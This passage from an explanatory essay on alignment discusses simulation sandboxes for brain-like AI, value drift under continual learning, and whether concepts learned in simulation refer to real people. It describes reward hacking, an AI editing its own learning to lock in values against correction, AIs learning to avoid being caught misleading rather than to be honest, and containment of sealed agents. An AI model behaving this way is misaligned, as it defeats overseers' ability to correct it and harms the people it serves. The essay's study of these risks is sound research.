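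This requirement is weaker than requiring learned values to last, but it is not trivial. Fifty successes show that the design works in worlds like those fifty, and the real world may differ from all of them in the same way. The released design may also differ from the tested one. Cannell expects an agent raised in a cartoon world to have senses fitted to cartoons, so an innate detector for cartoon smiles would need replacing before the final childhood, and the new detector would have to bind to the right thing. If developers use the shortcut of copying circuits from earlier agents, something learned in simulation carries over to the real world. An agent moved whole from simulation into the real world brings all its learned values with it, so whether they last matters as much for that agent as for the villager in the hospital.

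### The price of one more run

Cannell argues that this testing should cost very little extra. If developers need *N* experimental training runs to find a working design anyway, they can do all *N* in simboxes and then one more outside. In the discussion under the post, he estimated that the additional run would cost less than $10 million. He assumed that a brain-sized model performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and trains for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. That gives 10²⁵ operations, which would take a single 2022 graphics chip around 300 years.

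A thousand such chips could do the work in under four months. To gain thirty years of experience in that time, about a hundred copies of the agent would have to live in parallel and pool what they learned, which is how Cannell expects training to work. This is fairly easy in a simulation, but in the real world people would have to spend time with the hundred young AIs, and the estimate doesn't include carers' wages.

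The size of *N* is a bigger uncertainty. McCluskey accepts that people mostly learn altruism, but notes that evolution may have taken half a billion years to produce the genetic nudges that make them learn it. Finding replacements by trial and error could take a huge number of simboxes. Byrnes expects human social instincts to consist of about thirty separable reactions, and guesses that Cannell expects about five. Cannell replied that much of the research project is working out these instincts, then testing and improving them in simulation. At his estimated price per trial, a thousand full-length trials would cost up to $10 billion.

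Cannell would save money by having agents share most of their memories and skills, because computer memory is the scarcest resource. He estimates that a cluster of a thousand chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once if they shared most of their minds. McCluskey doubts that developers can do this and also test a wide range of instincts. Sharing also weakens the evidence, because good results from a hundred agents with mostly the same mind may be little stronger evidence than a good result from one.

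Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the formula leaves out the work of creating the AI's experience. AI models learn quickly from the internet because people have already written it, but a sealed AI must not read about computers or simulations, so developers would have to generate a whole civilisation's worth of experience for it. Cannell answered that the agent needs only a lifetime in a world, as people did before the internet, and that games already provide fairly rich worlds. That answer is reasonable for a brain-like AI that learns as efficiently as a person, but it would not work for today's leading models, which owe much of their ability to human writing.

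### Potions and unknown algorithms

The same participant asked how a simbox could test an AI that makes itself more intelligent. Suppose an agent in a fantasy world brews a potion that doubles its intelligence. To make the potion work, the developers could give the agent more computing power, but the first general AIs will probably already use nearly all the computing power the developers have. They could give it a better learning algorithm, but if they knew of one, they would have used it already.

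Cannell replied that brains are already close to the limits of efficiency, so an AI that matched them would have little room to improve its algorithms. If there were room, developers could build each new discovery into the next simbox, or give it to agents through a potion halfway through a run. But this would test only improvements somebody has already found, and an AI that left the simbox might find an algorithm nobody had thought of and become far more capable than any agent in the tests. Developers can use magic to test what an agent does when it suddenly has more power over others, but not what it would want once it could think thoughts that no test subject could.

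McCluskey is less worried about this, and sees less than a 1% chance that the simbox would hold back a runaway growth in intelligence that then happened outside it. He worries more about scale. A village is probably large enough to reveal many kinds of psychopath, but not to show how an AI treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an AI less ambitious than it would be in ours. In a world with apparently unlimited resources, it might try to build a computer the size of a planet, which the simulation could not run. Cannell would avoid this by giving the world a physics in which minds are not made of matter and nobody can build a computer. But then testers could not see whether an agent would copy itself or build other AIs, which are among the first things an AI in the real world might do with its power.

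### From a world without computers

Byrnes calls simbox testing an excellent idea and wants researchers to start building the software for it now. But he thinks of it as an extra layer of protection, and his confidence in it depends on whether the developers already have a theory of why a design should be altruistic. If they do, they can work out how the design might fail and build worlds to provoke those failures. For example, if the AI's concern for others depends on recognising distress, they can include people who hide their distress and others who fake it. If they have no theory and just adjust the design until it passes, they don't know which features of the simulation the result depends on. The same training procedure could then produce a kind AI in the simbox and a dangerous one outside.

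Keeping the AI ignorant makes this worse. An agent that has never heard of computation is easier to contain, but its world is less like ours. Byrnes thinks the effects of an AI learning about computers are hard to reason about and risky to test in a simbox. He also does not think current theory is good enough to ensure that the only remaining dangers are ones simboxes can test. McCluskey sees the same conflict between realism and containment. He is fairly confident that researchers could keep an AI inside if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what happens when they trade it off against other goals.

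Cannell replied that people born in AD 2000 seem about as well aligned as people born in AD 0, and that any useful design should be at least as robust. The comparison fits his plan quite well, because a child born in 2000 grows up in the new world, just as the final AI would. But it doesn't cover abilities that no person has, such as running a thousand copies of oneself. A less comforting example is sexual attraction, which Cannell thinks binds to learned ideas of the human form by proxy matching. In a world with photographs and films, the same innate machinery makes people desire images. The drive did not change and each person grew up normally, yet people came to desire something new because of a technology that didn't exist when the drive evolved. Concern for others might similarly attach to convincing simulations of happy people.

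Cannell said that one might ideally want theory but would mostly settle for tinkering, which had driven most progress in deep learning. Byrnes thought he was being too modest, since the simbox plan already contains specific ideas about how altruism forms and how it could go wrong. One of these, proxy matching, predicts that an agent will care about the wrong things if its early surroundings mislead its innate detectors. Developers could check that prediction by varying the surroundings. A design that failed in exactly the cases where the theory predicted failure would be much better evidence than one that passed every test.

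### Builders who skip the tests

Even a perfect simbox wouldn't stop other laboratories from building AI without one. In an earlier discussion, one participant asked Cannell what would happen if DeepMind raised its AI in a sealed world and Meta raised one without any seal a year later. The first AI couldn't help stop the second if it knew nothing of the real world. Cannell answered that the simbox is part of the development process, and that the developers would release an AI once the design was ready. He hoped that if the careful laboratory finished first, its lead would grow so quickly that the other would no longer matter. He also suggested that laboratories could compete on shared altruism tests while keeping their code secret.

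This hope is in tension with his view that brains are near the limits of efficiency, which suggests slower gains. The lead might still grow, because one training run gives a laboratory as many copies of the trained AI as it can afford to run. But the careful laboratory has to finish first, and McCluskey thinks failure is the most likely outcome, either because the simulations cost too much to be competitive or because someone releases an AI after too little testing. He still sees a fair amount of promise in simboxes, though his doubts about Cannell's broader claims grew as he examined them.

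Competition would also give laboratories a reason to release agents despite the rule that they stay inside. Suppose a laboratory has an adult AI that gave up its life for everyone in the final test, and a rival is a few months behind. Raising a new AI of the same design in the real world would use up that lead, while the one in the simbox is ready now. Cannell's exception for agents of high strategic value would seem to apply, but if the laboratory released the AI, it would be relying on values formed in a world of magic.

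## The case that the real world decides adult values

Byrnes assumes that values formed in a simulated world would not last after release. In January 2026 he added a passage to his series on brain-like AI about who controls what such an AI learns from. Reinforcement learning researchers are used to choosing everything an agent experiences in training, and Byrnes thinks this habit misleads them when the agent never stops learning. Programmers choose the AI's childhood environment, but the AI will eventually act in, and keep learning from, a world that nobody designed.

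Byrnes compares the programmers to parents, who can often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home. Then the child moves to a distant city and gradually finds that other habits and beliefs suit them better, whether the parents like it or not. A continual learner would likewise settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting its reward function favours in the real world. Its adult values would depend on the reward function *R* and the real-world experience *W*, and hardly at all on the childhood *C*. Anyone who wants an AI to have good values after many years in the world should therefore "mostly forget about the childhood environment". Byrnes calls this a starting point and then qualifies it.

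### Two accounts of growing up

Byrnes made an earlier version of the argument in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), which compares two accounts of how people develop. In one, children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. In the other, people keep learning what suits their innate rewards in each new setting, first with their parents, then with friends, then as adults. Byrnes thinks the second is generally right. He cites twin and adoption studies, people who behave quite differently with their families than with their friends, and cultural changes such as the swing in American opinion on gay marriage and the spread of mobile phones.

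The cultural examples are weaker than they look. A country's opinions can change because younger people replace older ones, even if no individual changes their mind. Someone who buys a phone picks up a new habit but doesn't necessarily give up any of their values.

Byrnes also explains why adults would not simply stay as they were. People keep moving house, changing jobs and falling in love, so they try other ways of living, at least briefly, and some of these appeal to them more than what they grew up with. He allows exceptions, such as childhood phobias and regional accents. A reader commented on the post that there are so many possible experiences that a person might need more than a lifetime to reach the ones that would change them. If so, parents could have a lasting effect just by influencing where a child starts exploring.

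Another part of the 2023 argument applies poorly to AI. Byrnes says parents have little control over reward even during childhood. They may praise obedience a few times a day, and the child may not enjoy the praise, while a child who likes thinking defiant thoughts might get that private pleasure 3,000 times a day. An AI's makers have much more control because they write the reward function. They could still fail to shape its adult values, but only because of what happens after release.

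### A value that fades

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes separates two kinds of learning that go on throughout life: one updates a person's picture of the world, and the other updates their desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda adds a fact but no desire. But somebody who tries an activity and enjoys it will want to do it again, and somebody with depression may stop enjoying an old hobby and no longer want to do it. Revaluation belongs to the second kind. Byrnes thinks it works roughly like temporal difference learning, a standard method in which an agent compares the reward it expected with what it got and adjusts its expectation.

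In the simplest version, an agent that values an act at *V* and receives reward *r* for it moves *V* a fixed fraction α of the way towards *r*. If *V*₀ is the value it started with, then after *n* experiences

*V*(*n*) = *r* + (*V*₀ − *r*)(1 − α)ⁿ.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take again the AI that is rewarded for relief on a nearby face. In the village, illnesses were mild and the truth about them nearly always brought relief, so the AI came to value telling patients the truth at 1.0. In the hospital the truth is often bad news, and the same act earns only 0.2 on average. If each experience closes 1% of the gap, then

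*V*(*n*) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Truths told in the hospital | Value of telling the truth | Share of the original gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.68 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 460 | 0.21 | 1% |

The last column shows how strongly this value still depends on childhood. Childhood's influence halves about every 69 experiences. A second AI that started at 0, because its upbringing left it indifferent to the truth, would reach 0.20 after 460 experiences. By then the two AIs would be almost impossible to tell apart.

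The AI's behaviour could change much sooner. If it values comforting half-truths at 0.5, it will start to prefer them after telling the truth 98 times. By then it no longer wants to be honest, even though it can still explain a diagnosis as well as before and its reward function hasn't changed.

How long this takes depends on how often the experience comes up. A busy hospital AI might tell 460 patients the truth within weeks. A person who faced a moral choice once a month would need 38 years to face it 460 times, which may be one reason people seem to keep more of their upbringing than the formula suggests. If a hundred copies of an AI each faced that choice monthly and pooled their experience, they would reach 460 in under five months. Byrnes's starting model may therefore fit a widely copied AI better than it fits the people he bases it on.

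### Where the example breaks

The formula depends on the number of experiences, so a value the AI never tests will never change. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he might well find smoking rewarding and doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. An AI that understood itself well enough could do the same, for instance by refusing to work on a ward where honesty goes badly so often that the AI would stop caring about honesty.

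Dislikes get this protection without any foresight, as with the AI that seldom lied because it disliked lying. But an AI that enjoys telling the truth will keep telling it and keep being disappointed. Dislikes from childhood should therefore outlast enthusiasms, which fits Byrnes's choice of phobias as an exception. This suggests that the AI's makers would do better to teach it to hate deceiving patients than to love being honest with them. However, avoidance can also preserve a change for the worse, since the AI that switched to half-truths would not find out if patients later came to welcome the truth.

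Some reactions survive even when the person does have the experience. Byrnes borrows the idea of a "trapped prior" from the writer Scott Alexander. If just thinking of a spider causes strong fear, then a harmless garden spider causes it too. The brain has no separate signal to mark the fear as a mistake, so even seeing thousands of spiders may not change it. In the formula, the reaction supplies its own *r*, so there is no gap to close.

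The example also fails if the AI does something irreversible early. Suppose that after 50 experiences the hospital asks it to write permanent rules for what thousands of other medical AIs may tell their patients. It still values the truth at 0.68 and half-truths at 0.5, so it writes rules that require honesty. Nobody can change the rules later, so what it would have wanted after 460 experiences makes no difference. If the request had come after 100 experiences, it would have chosen half-truths. Byrnes expects powerful AI to take irreversible actions quickly, which is one of his main reasons for thinking childhood matters.

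Self-modification is another. An AI that could edit its own code might set α to zero after ten experiences, and its value for honesty would then stay at 0.92. It could also review changes to its desires before they took effect and cancel the ones it disliked, or build a successor that wanted the same things. Byrnes thinks developers should expect this by default from any AI with plans for the distant future, for the same reason that an agent judging by its present goals would refuse the ecstasy implant. He doesn't think every AI would reason this way, since people are often glad that their desires change as they get older.

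Byrnes also accepts that human upbringing has lasting effects. People who grow up in very different cultures and religions end up with systematically different ideas of a good life. He cites feral children and Romanian orphanages as more extreme cases. People might all settle into whichever culture suited them best if they had unlimited time, but they don't. An AI's childhood could also be far stranger than any human one. Byrnes therefore concludes that the childhood environment is worth designing, and he disagrees with those who favour upbringing largely about how soon its influence fades.

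### Whether to keep correcting the AI's desires

If desires drift after release, the makers might try to switch off the second kind of learning and leave the first running. The AI would keep learning medicine but still want what it wanted on its last day in the village. Byrnes examines this idea in the 2025 post and finds serious problems whether the learning continues or stops. He restates them as a dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026).

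If the AI keeps learning, its desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including the function's mistakes. An AI rewarded for good human feedback may learn to get it by threatening people's families, and one rewarded for signs of happiness may alter people so that they show more of them. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and Byrnes calls the process that leads to it over-sculpting. In a mild case, the coding model Composer put off risky edits by asking questions. Byrnes challenges anyone to write a reward function for supporting human well-being, and promises to explain how an AI could game it.

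Even if the AI's values stop updating, representation drift remains a problem because its concepts keep changing as it learns more. Suppose an AI that wants to be helpful could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of what it associates with helping and conflict with the rest. A person would think the case over and notice how each option felt. An AI without human-like moral reactions can't do that, and Byrnes says it might form a preference almost at random or come to dislike every option. He thinks people underestimate the problem because a term like "human flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good". They consult their own moral reactions when deciding whether something new counts as flourishing, so the concept seems easy to apply to new cases.

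Language models seem to handle such questions well, and a commenter on the 2025 post gave Claude as an example. Byrnes answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so most of the strange cases people think to ask about are not really new to the model. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he adds that language models get their abilities mostly by imitating people, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of how an AI that learns from reward would behave.

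Byrnes doubts that there is always a right moment to stop the learning, after the AI has learned what its makers meant but before it finds the loopholes. An AI could learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught immediately annoys somebody. If villagers reacted only to the lies they noticed, they would teach the wrong rule from the first day, and stopping early would preserve it.

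People seem to avoid the worst of both problems, and Byrnes has changed his mind about why. He thinks the brain has a learned detector for thoughts about other people, which updates when a real person is present and pauses when nobody is there. This would explain why people can repeatedly neglect an absent friend without penalty and still not learn that absent friends don't matter. In 2025 he attributed much of human decency to this pause. In 2026 he wrote that pausing alone produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that people are kind to those they cannot see because their reward function responds to the belief that somebody is happy or suffering.

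Byrnes mostly prefers to let the learning continue, if he has to choose. Human societies already live with this, since each generation revises the values of the last. Fixing a value such as opposition to torture would make the AI more predictable, but it would also rule out some moral progress, and the fixed value might be brittle in a very different world. He hopes that the makers can postpone the hardest cases by having the AI think and give advice before anyone deploys radical new technology, though he admits that thinking alone could disrupt its concepts. He also hopes that the AI would use foresight to protect the values it finds important. If it does, childhood would matter again, because an AI that starts protecting its values soon after release will protect the ones it brought from the village.

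### From upbringing to the reward function

The main consequence for brain-like AI is that designers should shift effort from the upbringing to the reward function. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point", and his revised series makes its design a research priority. He argues that learning alone does not produce good motives. If DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

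Byrnes thinks the reward has to depend partly on what the AI is thinking. If it depends only on visible behaviour and results, an AI that breaks a rule unnoticed gets the benefit without the penalty, and so learns that doing this is a good idea. He proposes starting from two human drives. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at the thought that someone else feels good and displeasure at the thought that they feel bad. Approval Reward is pleasure in other people's good opinion, and Byrnes believes that pride and respect for social norms grow out of it. With Sympathy Reward, an AI in the hospital pharmacy would find it unpleasant to think of a patient in pain two floors up, even though it couldn't see the patient's face and nobody was watching.

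Even these drives leave some room for upbringing. Byrnes describes two ways a person might come to take pride in honesty. They might admire honest people and want their approval, or they might hate being confused, enjoy working things out, and come to admire anyone who does the same. The first way depends on who the AI grows up around, and Byrnes worries that it would mostly teach the AI to seem honest, since approval depends on seeming honest. He prefers the second, which depends more on an innate drive that programmers could write, though he is still unsure how it works in people.

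A simulated childhood would still be useful as a preview of the AI's adult values. In the worked example, honesty lost its value because the truth brought more relief in the village than in the hospital. If the villagers had been as ill as real patients, the AI would have begun to prefer half-truths before release, and its makers could have noticed and changed the reward function. To reveal such a fault, the simulation would have to be realistic and run long enough for the AI's values to settle. Cannell's use of simulation is similar.

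### What defenders of upbringing can reply

A reward function may leave much of an AI's adult values undecided. The reader who mentioned Claude also argued that people learn much of their morality from culture. Until the 18th century almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people saw slaves suffer every day and presumably had the same social instincts as people now. Utilitarian concern for distant strangers came largely from deliberate reasoning, and some people who have held the idea long enough now feel it strongly. If this is right, two AIs with identical drives could end up wanting very different things, depending on what others taught them.

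This is a good argument against relying on drives alone, but it gives less support for relying on childhood in particular. Adults absorb culture too, and a released AI would spend far longer in real-world culture than in the village's.

Minai (2025), an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, defends early training more directly in *Position Paper*. Minai agrees that continual learning could erase an AI's "factory settings" for good behaviour, but thinks the current order of training makes this more likely. Developers now build a very capable model first and teach it to behave afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Minai proposes teaching values in stages from the beginning, with each stage suited to what the AI can do at the time. A child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and owners house-train a puppy before its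 behaviour becomes too complex. The aim is to embed the values so deeply that the AI would find it mentally intolerable to violate or erase them.

This reply is harder for Byrnes to dismiss, because its premise is that the AI never stops learning. The makers would deliberately protect the AI's values in the same way that avoidance protects dislikes. This protection has the same drawback, because the AI could not easily correct a value that turned out to be wrong for the hospital.

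Minai argues by analogy with children and pets, but does not explain why the AI would find it intolerable to abandon a value that the reward function no longer supported. Minai also concedes that even deep values may fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people. If the AI lied once in an emergency and the patient was visibly relieved, it would have its first evidence that lying can be rewarded.

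## Whether values learned in simulation concern simulated or real people

An AI could keep a value all its life and still disappoint its makers, if the value was about something other than what they had assumed. Suppose the AI spends part of its simulated childhood looking after younger children. It feeds them, comforts them and nurses them when they are ill, and it comes to want them to be well. Its makers then release it from the simulation to work on a real children's ward.

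It may have become attached to the particular children it knew in the village. It may care about anything with a child's face and voice, or about any being that can suffer. In the village its behaviour would look much the same in each case, because every child there was one it knew, had a face and cried when hurt. On the ward its behaviour would differ:

| What the AI meets after release | If it is attached to the village children | If it responds to childlike faces and voices | If it cares about any being that can suffer |
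|---|---|---|---|
| A crying patient | Helps only if helping is useful to it | Helps | Helps |
| A silent patient with a bandaged face | Helps only if helping is useful to it | May overlook the child | Helps |
| A lifelike talking doll | Ignores it | Tries to comfort it | Ignores it, once it understands dolls |
| The village, saved on a disk | Wants it running again | Takes little interest until it sees the children on a screen | Depends on whether simulated children can suffer |

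People can learn to care about a particular person. In an experiment described by USC Dornsife, psychologists linked another person's joy to a reward for the participant. Participants came to care more about that person, and the effect was subtle but continued after the rewards stopped. An AI that learned to care about particular simulated villagers in this way might work on the ward mainly to pay for the computer that runs their village.

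The AI might also conclude that the best thing it could do for children is to simulate more of them. Suppose it wants as many happy children as possible. It values a real child at *w*ᵣ and a simulated one at *w*ₛ, and keeping each of them happy costs *c*ᵣ and *c*ₛ. It gets more for its money from simulation whenever

*w*ₛ / *w*ᵣ > *c*ₛ / *c*ᵣ.

If a simulated child takes a thousandth of the resources a real one does, an AI that valued the real child a hundred times as much would still devote all its resources to simulations. This assumes the AI wants more happy children to exist. An AI that only wanted to relieve the suffering of existing children would gain nothing by creating more.

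An AI that cares about every being that can suffer could still have this preference for simulation, because simulated children may have feelings too, though philosophers disagree about that. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, argue that on some theories of consciousness, including panpsychism, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a brain in a vat. If so, children who exist only as software might feel nothing, in which case an AI that filled computers with them would be wasting its effort.

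### What the word "child" refers to

This raises an older philosophical question about what makes a thought concern one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* defines semantic externalism as the view that the meanings of people's sentences and the contents of their thoughts depend on their external, causal environment. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1975 with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth. Neither knows any chemistry, and both call the liquid "water". Their minds seem the same from the inside, but Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because those are the liquids each has dealt with.

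In 1981 Putnam applied the idea to a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. When this brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its word "brain" refers to the brains in its simulated world. It isn't one of those, so the thought is false. Putnam concluded that people can rule out having always been brains in vats.

By the same reasoning, if Putnam is right, the AI's word "child" refers to simulated children, because they caused it to use the word in the village. The AI is then mistaken when it looks around the ward and thinks "these are children", just as Oscar would be if he landed on Twin Earth and called its rivers water. Strictly speaking, its wish that children be well would leave out the patients. Internalists would disagree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*,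 they hold that the content of a thought depends only on properties of the thinker's body, such as the brain. On that view, moving from the village to the ward would not change what the AI's wish is about.

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts part of Putnam's conclusion but not his argument for it. He points out that a causal connection is not enough to make a word refer. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things released, and they had contact with fire, but the word referred to nothing. Chalmers also thinks that some words shift their reference more easily than others. For somebody who has always lived in a simulation, "hair" refers to virtual hair and "Tucson" to a virtual city. But "friend" and "action" mean much the same inside and outside, so such a person can truly have friends, provided the friends have minds.

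If "child" names a biological kind, it works like "hair", and the AI's word doesn't apply to the patients. The word does apply to them if it means a young person who depends on adults, which makes it more like "friend". This gives developers a reason to build an AI's concern around relations such as needing help. Balogh did something similar on a small scale by switching from names to roles, which let the child network help newcomers it had never met.

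Chalmers is better known for arguing that simulated things are real. If people discovered that they had always lived in a simulation, Chalmers says, they should conclude that tables exist and are made of bits, much as they once learned that tables are made of atoms. In the later book *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that people can live a good life in a simulation. On this view the village children are real digital objects, and if they are conscious, they may have lives worth protecting. That makes the AI's attachment to them more reasonable, but it gives the AI no reason to care about anyone else. Chalmers also accepts that, from outside the simulation, a virtual hand is not a hand.

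Another of Chalmers's cases bears on how long the AI's words would keep the meanings they had in the village. Somebody connects you to a simulation without your knowledge, and you seem to be in Las Vegas. Your belief that you are there is false, because your idea of Las Vegas is anchored to the reality where you have spent most of your life. The released AI's ideas would be anchored to the village. If the anchor depends on where one has spent the most time, then after twenty years of simulated childhood, the AI's word "child" might start to refer to real children in its third decade on the ward. But its behaviour need not change when that happens, which suggests that what its words refer to is a poor guide to what it will do.

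One can avoid the anchor by reading the AI's concepts structurally, so that "child" means whatever plays the role that children played in the village. Real patients would then qualify, because they are small, need care and grow up. The village children would also qualify, so this reading does not stop the AI from preferring simulations that take few resources to run. It also leaves open which features belong to the role. If all the village children recovered from their illnesses, a dying patient may fit the role less well.

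Neither reading determines what the AI will want. If Oscar's double visits Earth on a hot day and is handed a glass of water, the liquid is not what he calls water, but he will still drink it, because his thirst responds to how it looks and tastes. Reference affects what people want only when they care about having the original. Many widows, for example, would refuse to exchange a wedding ring for a perfect copy. An AI whose concern worked like thirst would help the patients, but one whose concern worked like the widows' attachment to their rings might decide that the patients were not the children it loved, especially if it learned that the village had been a simulation.

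### Translating a goal into a new model

The problem is sharper for an agent with an explicit goal. If its utility function scores the possible states in one model of the world, and the agent adopts a better model with different states, the old scores no longer apply. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, an ontology being an agent's account of what exists. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then learned quantum mechanics, its new model might not contain atoms as distinct objects.

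De Blanc's method is to find a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If *U*(*o*) is the score of an old state *o*, the agent gives a new state *s* the score

*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*),

where φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the map assigns to *o* when the agent looks up *s*, and the sum runs over all the old states.

De Blanc tried this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program searched for the map together with a second map in the opposite direction, looking for the pair that let each model best reproduce the other's predictions about where the agent would move and what it would see. The search could get stuck on poor answers,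 so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. The last row below shows what the same map would do to a different goal, standing in the second cell.

| Cell in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 3 | 4 |
| New score if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New score if the goal was the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

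The goal of reaching the right end carries over perfectly, because the agent can recognise that cell in both models. With the other goal, the agent would value the middle cell about half as much as the second cell, because nothing in the old corridor matched the middle cell well. On the ward, the AI might likewise care half as much about a premature baby in an incubator as about a toddler with a cold, because the toddler has an obvious counterpart in the village and the baby may not.

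De Blanc's method also matches states only by how they behave and what the agent observes, so it has to treat two models with the same structure as equivalent. If a simulated child behaved exactly like a real one, an AI using this method would treat them as interchangeable, even if only the real child could feel anything. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It would be easier to define the agent's goal by what it perceives, since its senses stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent might manipulate the signals it receives instead of improving the world.

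Humans may be a closer comparison for a brain-like AI, which would not come with a table of scores to translate. In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, imagined a robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with particle physics. The program crashes because its goal refers to coins and the new model has none. According to Dai, people who learn physics go on dividing the world into themselves, other people and mere matter, and use physics as an extra tool in special cases. One reader remarked that knowing apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Dai doubted that the everyday division would still work in a future where people might have countless copies or merge their minds, and thought there might be no principled way to translate human values into a new model of the world.

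Dai also thought that losing faith in God was at most a mild ontological crisis, because the former believer's world still contains people and matter. Leaving the village seems to be about as big a change. Both the AI's old world and ours contain people, so a goal about people still makes sense. But the AI used to know one kind of child and now knows two, simulated and real, and it never learned growing up how to choose between them.

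Another reader suggested to Dai that people's values and their picture of the world develop together in childhood and then become harder to change. Adults therefore patch their values when their picture of the world changes, while their children grow up with new values. If a brain-like AI developed this way, its makers should teach it the difference between people and imitations early. Even in a village without computers, they could use dolls and puppet shows to do this.

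### Which cues trigger concern

The AI's behavior on the ward would depend on what triggers its concern, which is an empirical question. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that in people, innate brainstem circuits detect other humans by simple signs, such as a face, a way of walking or a voice, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". With learning, the thought of an absent friend comes to switch it on too. Byrnes is confident about this part of the theory but calls the account of compassion he builds on it speculative.

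Experiments with newborns support the idea of simple detectors. Vallortigara's *Born Knowing* reports that human babies and newly hatched chicks are drawn to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth inside a rounded outline, but show little interest in the same pattern upside down. Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) add that the chicks' preference extends to pictures of human faces. An AI with a detector this crude would probably respond to simulated faces, real faces and dolls. But the experiments measured attention, and a chick's approach to a picture of a face does not show that it wants the person pictured to be well.

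Resemblance alone would not make concern carry over for long. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes points out that people can feel quite differently about tofu and feta, even though the two are somewhat similar. A continual learner can also learn to treat real and simulated children differently if its reward function does. Suppose the AI's reward depends on a detector that responds to village faces but misses real ones, perhaps because real skin has a different texture. At first the AI helps the patients because they remind it of the village. But helping them brings no reward, so its desire to help would fade, as the desire to be honest did in the earlier example.

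The desire lasts only if the reward itself extends to the new case. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates this with fear of spiders. If people felt fear only while they could see a spider, closing their eyes would bring relief, and they would soon learn not to worry about hidden spiders. They don't learn this, because believing that a spider is nearby also triggers the fear. Similarly, the AI would have to find a real patient's suffering unpleasant in itself, not just expect it to be unpleasant because of what happened in the village. So even an AI that started out attached to the village children could come to care about its patients, if its detectors responded to them.

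Byrnes uses "the moral circle" to name the problem of getting an AI to care about the right people. Its concern can wrongly exclude people in several ways. In a hospital, for example, the AI might not think about a patient at all, or might notice the burns on a patient's face but not recognize the patient as a person. It might treat an abusive patient as an enemy, or consider a quiet one unimportant. It might also believe a patient is comfortable when she is hiding her pain.

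People have a motive for some of these mistakes. Somebody who suffers when others suffer can feel better by helping them, but also by looking away or deciding that they don't matter. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes an experiment in which people who expected empathy to be exhausting dehumanised a member of a stigmatised group. The effect disappeared when the researchers suggested that empathising would be inspiring and rewarding. An AI with human-like sympathy would have a similar motive on a ward with hundreds of patients in pain, but would have had much less of one in a village where only a few people were ill at a time.

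The opposite mistake is to care about things that have no feelings as if they had them. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. An AI that made this mistake might use a nurse's time to care for a teddy bear. Experience seems to affect which things people treat as having feelings. Byrnes speculates that before about 1300 to 800 BC, people in the Near East reacted to realistic images as if they were alive, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit one another. If that is right, an AI raised in a village without pictures might treat the first photograph it saw as a person.

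For an AI, Byrnes would replace the brainstem's detectors with ordinary machine-learning programs that recognise human faces and speech. He leans towards tuning them only to people and relying on people's concern for animals to protect animals. Developers could test these programs on photographs of real patients before release, without first settling what the AI's word "child" refers to. They could also separate the cues in the village by hiding some children's faces, giving dolls realistic voices, and having some children suffer out of sight. Photographs would not show whether the AI had learned to look away, so they would also need to fill the village with sick children for a while and record which ones the AI stopped visiting.

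## Whether skills transfer from simulation to reality better than goals

Robotics engineers regularly train machines in simulation and move them into the real world, but nearly all their measurements of what transfers are of skills. Researchers who study goals have worked mostly with small video games, where they found agents that stayed competent in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. Together, these results suggest that an AI raised in a simulated village would be able to do the work at the hospital but would have the wrong aims. How strongly they support that conclusion depends on what the experiments varied in training and what they kept fixed.

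### Ways of crossing the gap

Simulators differ from the physical world in many small ways. Real gears have slack, real parts bend and wear out, and real camera images are noisier than simulated ones. A robot that learned to walk on a simulated floor may depend on exactly how slippery that floor was.

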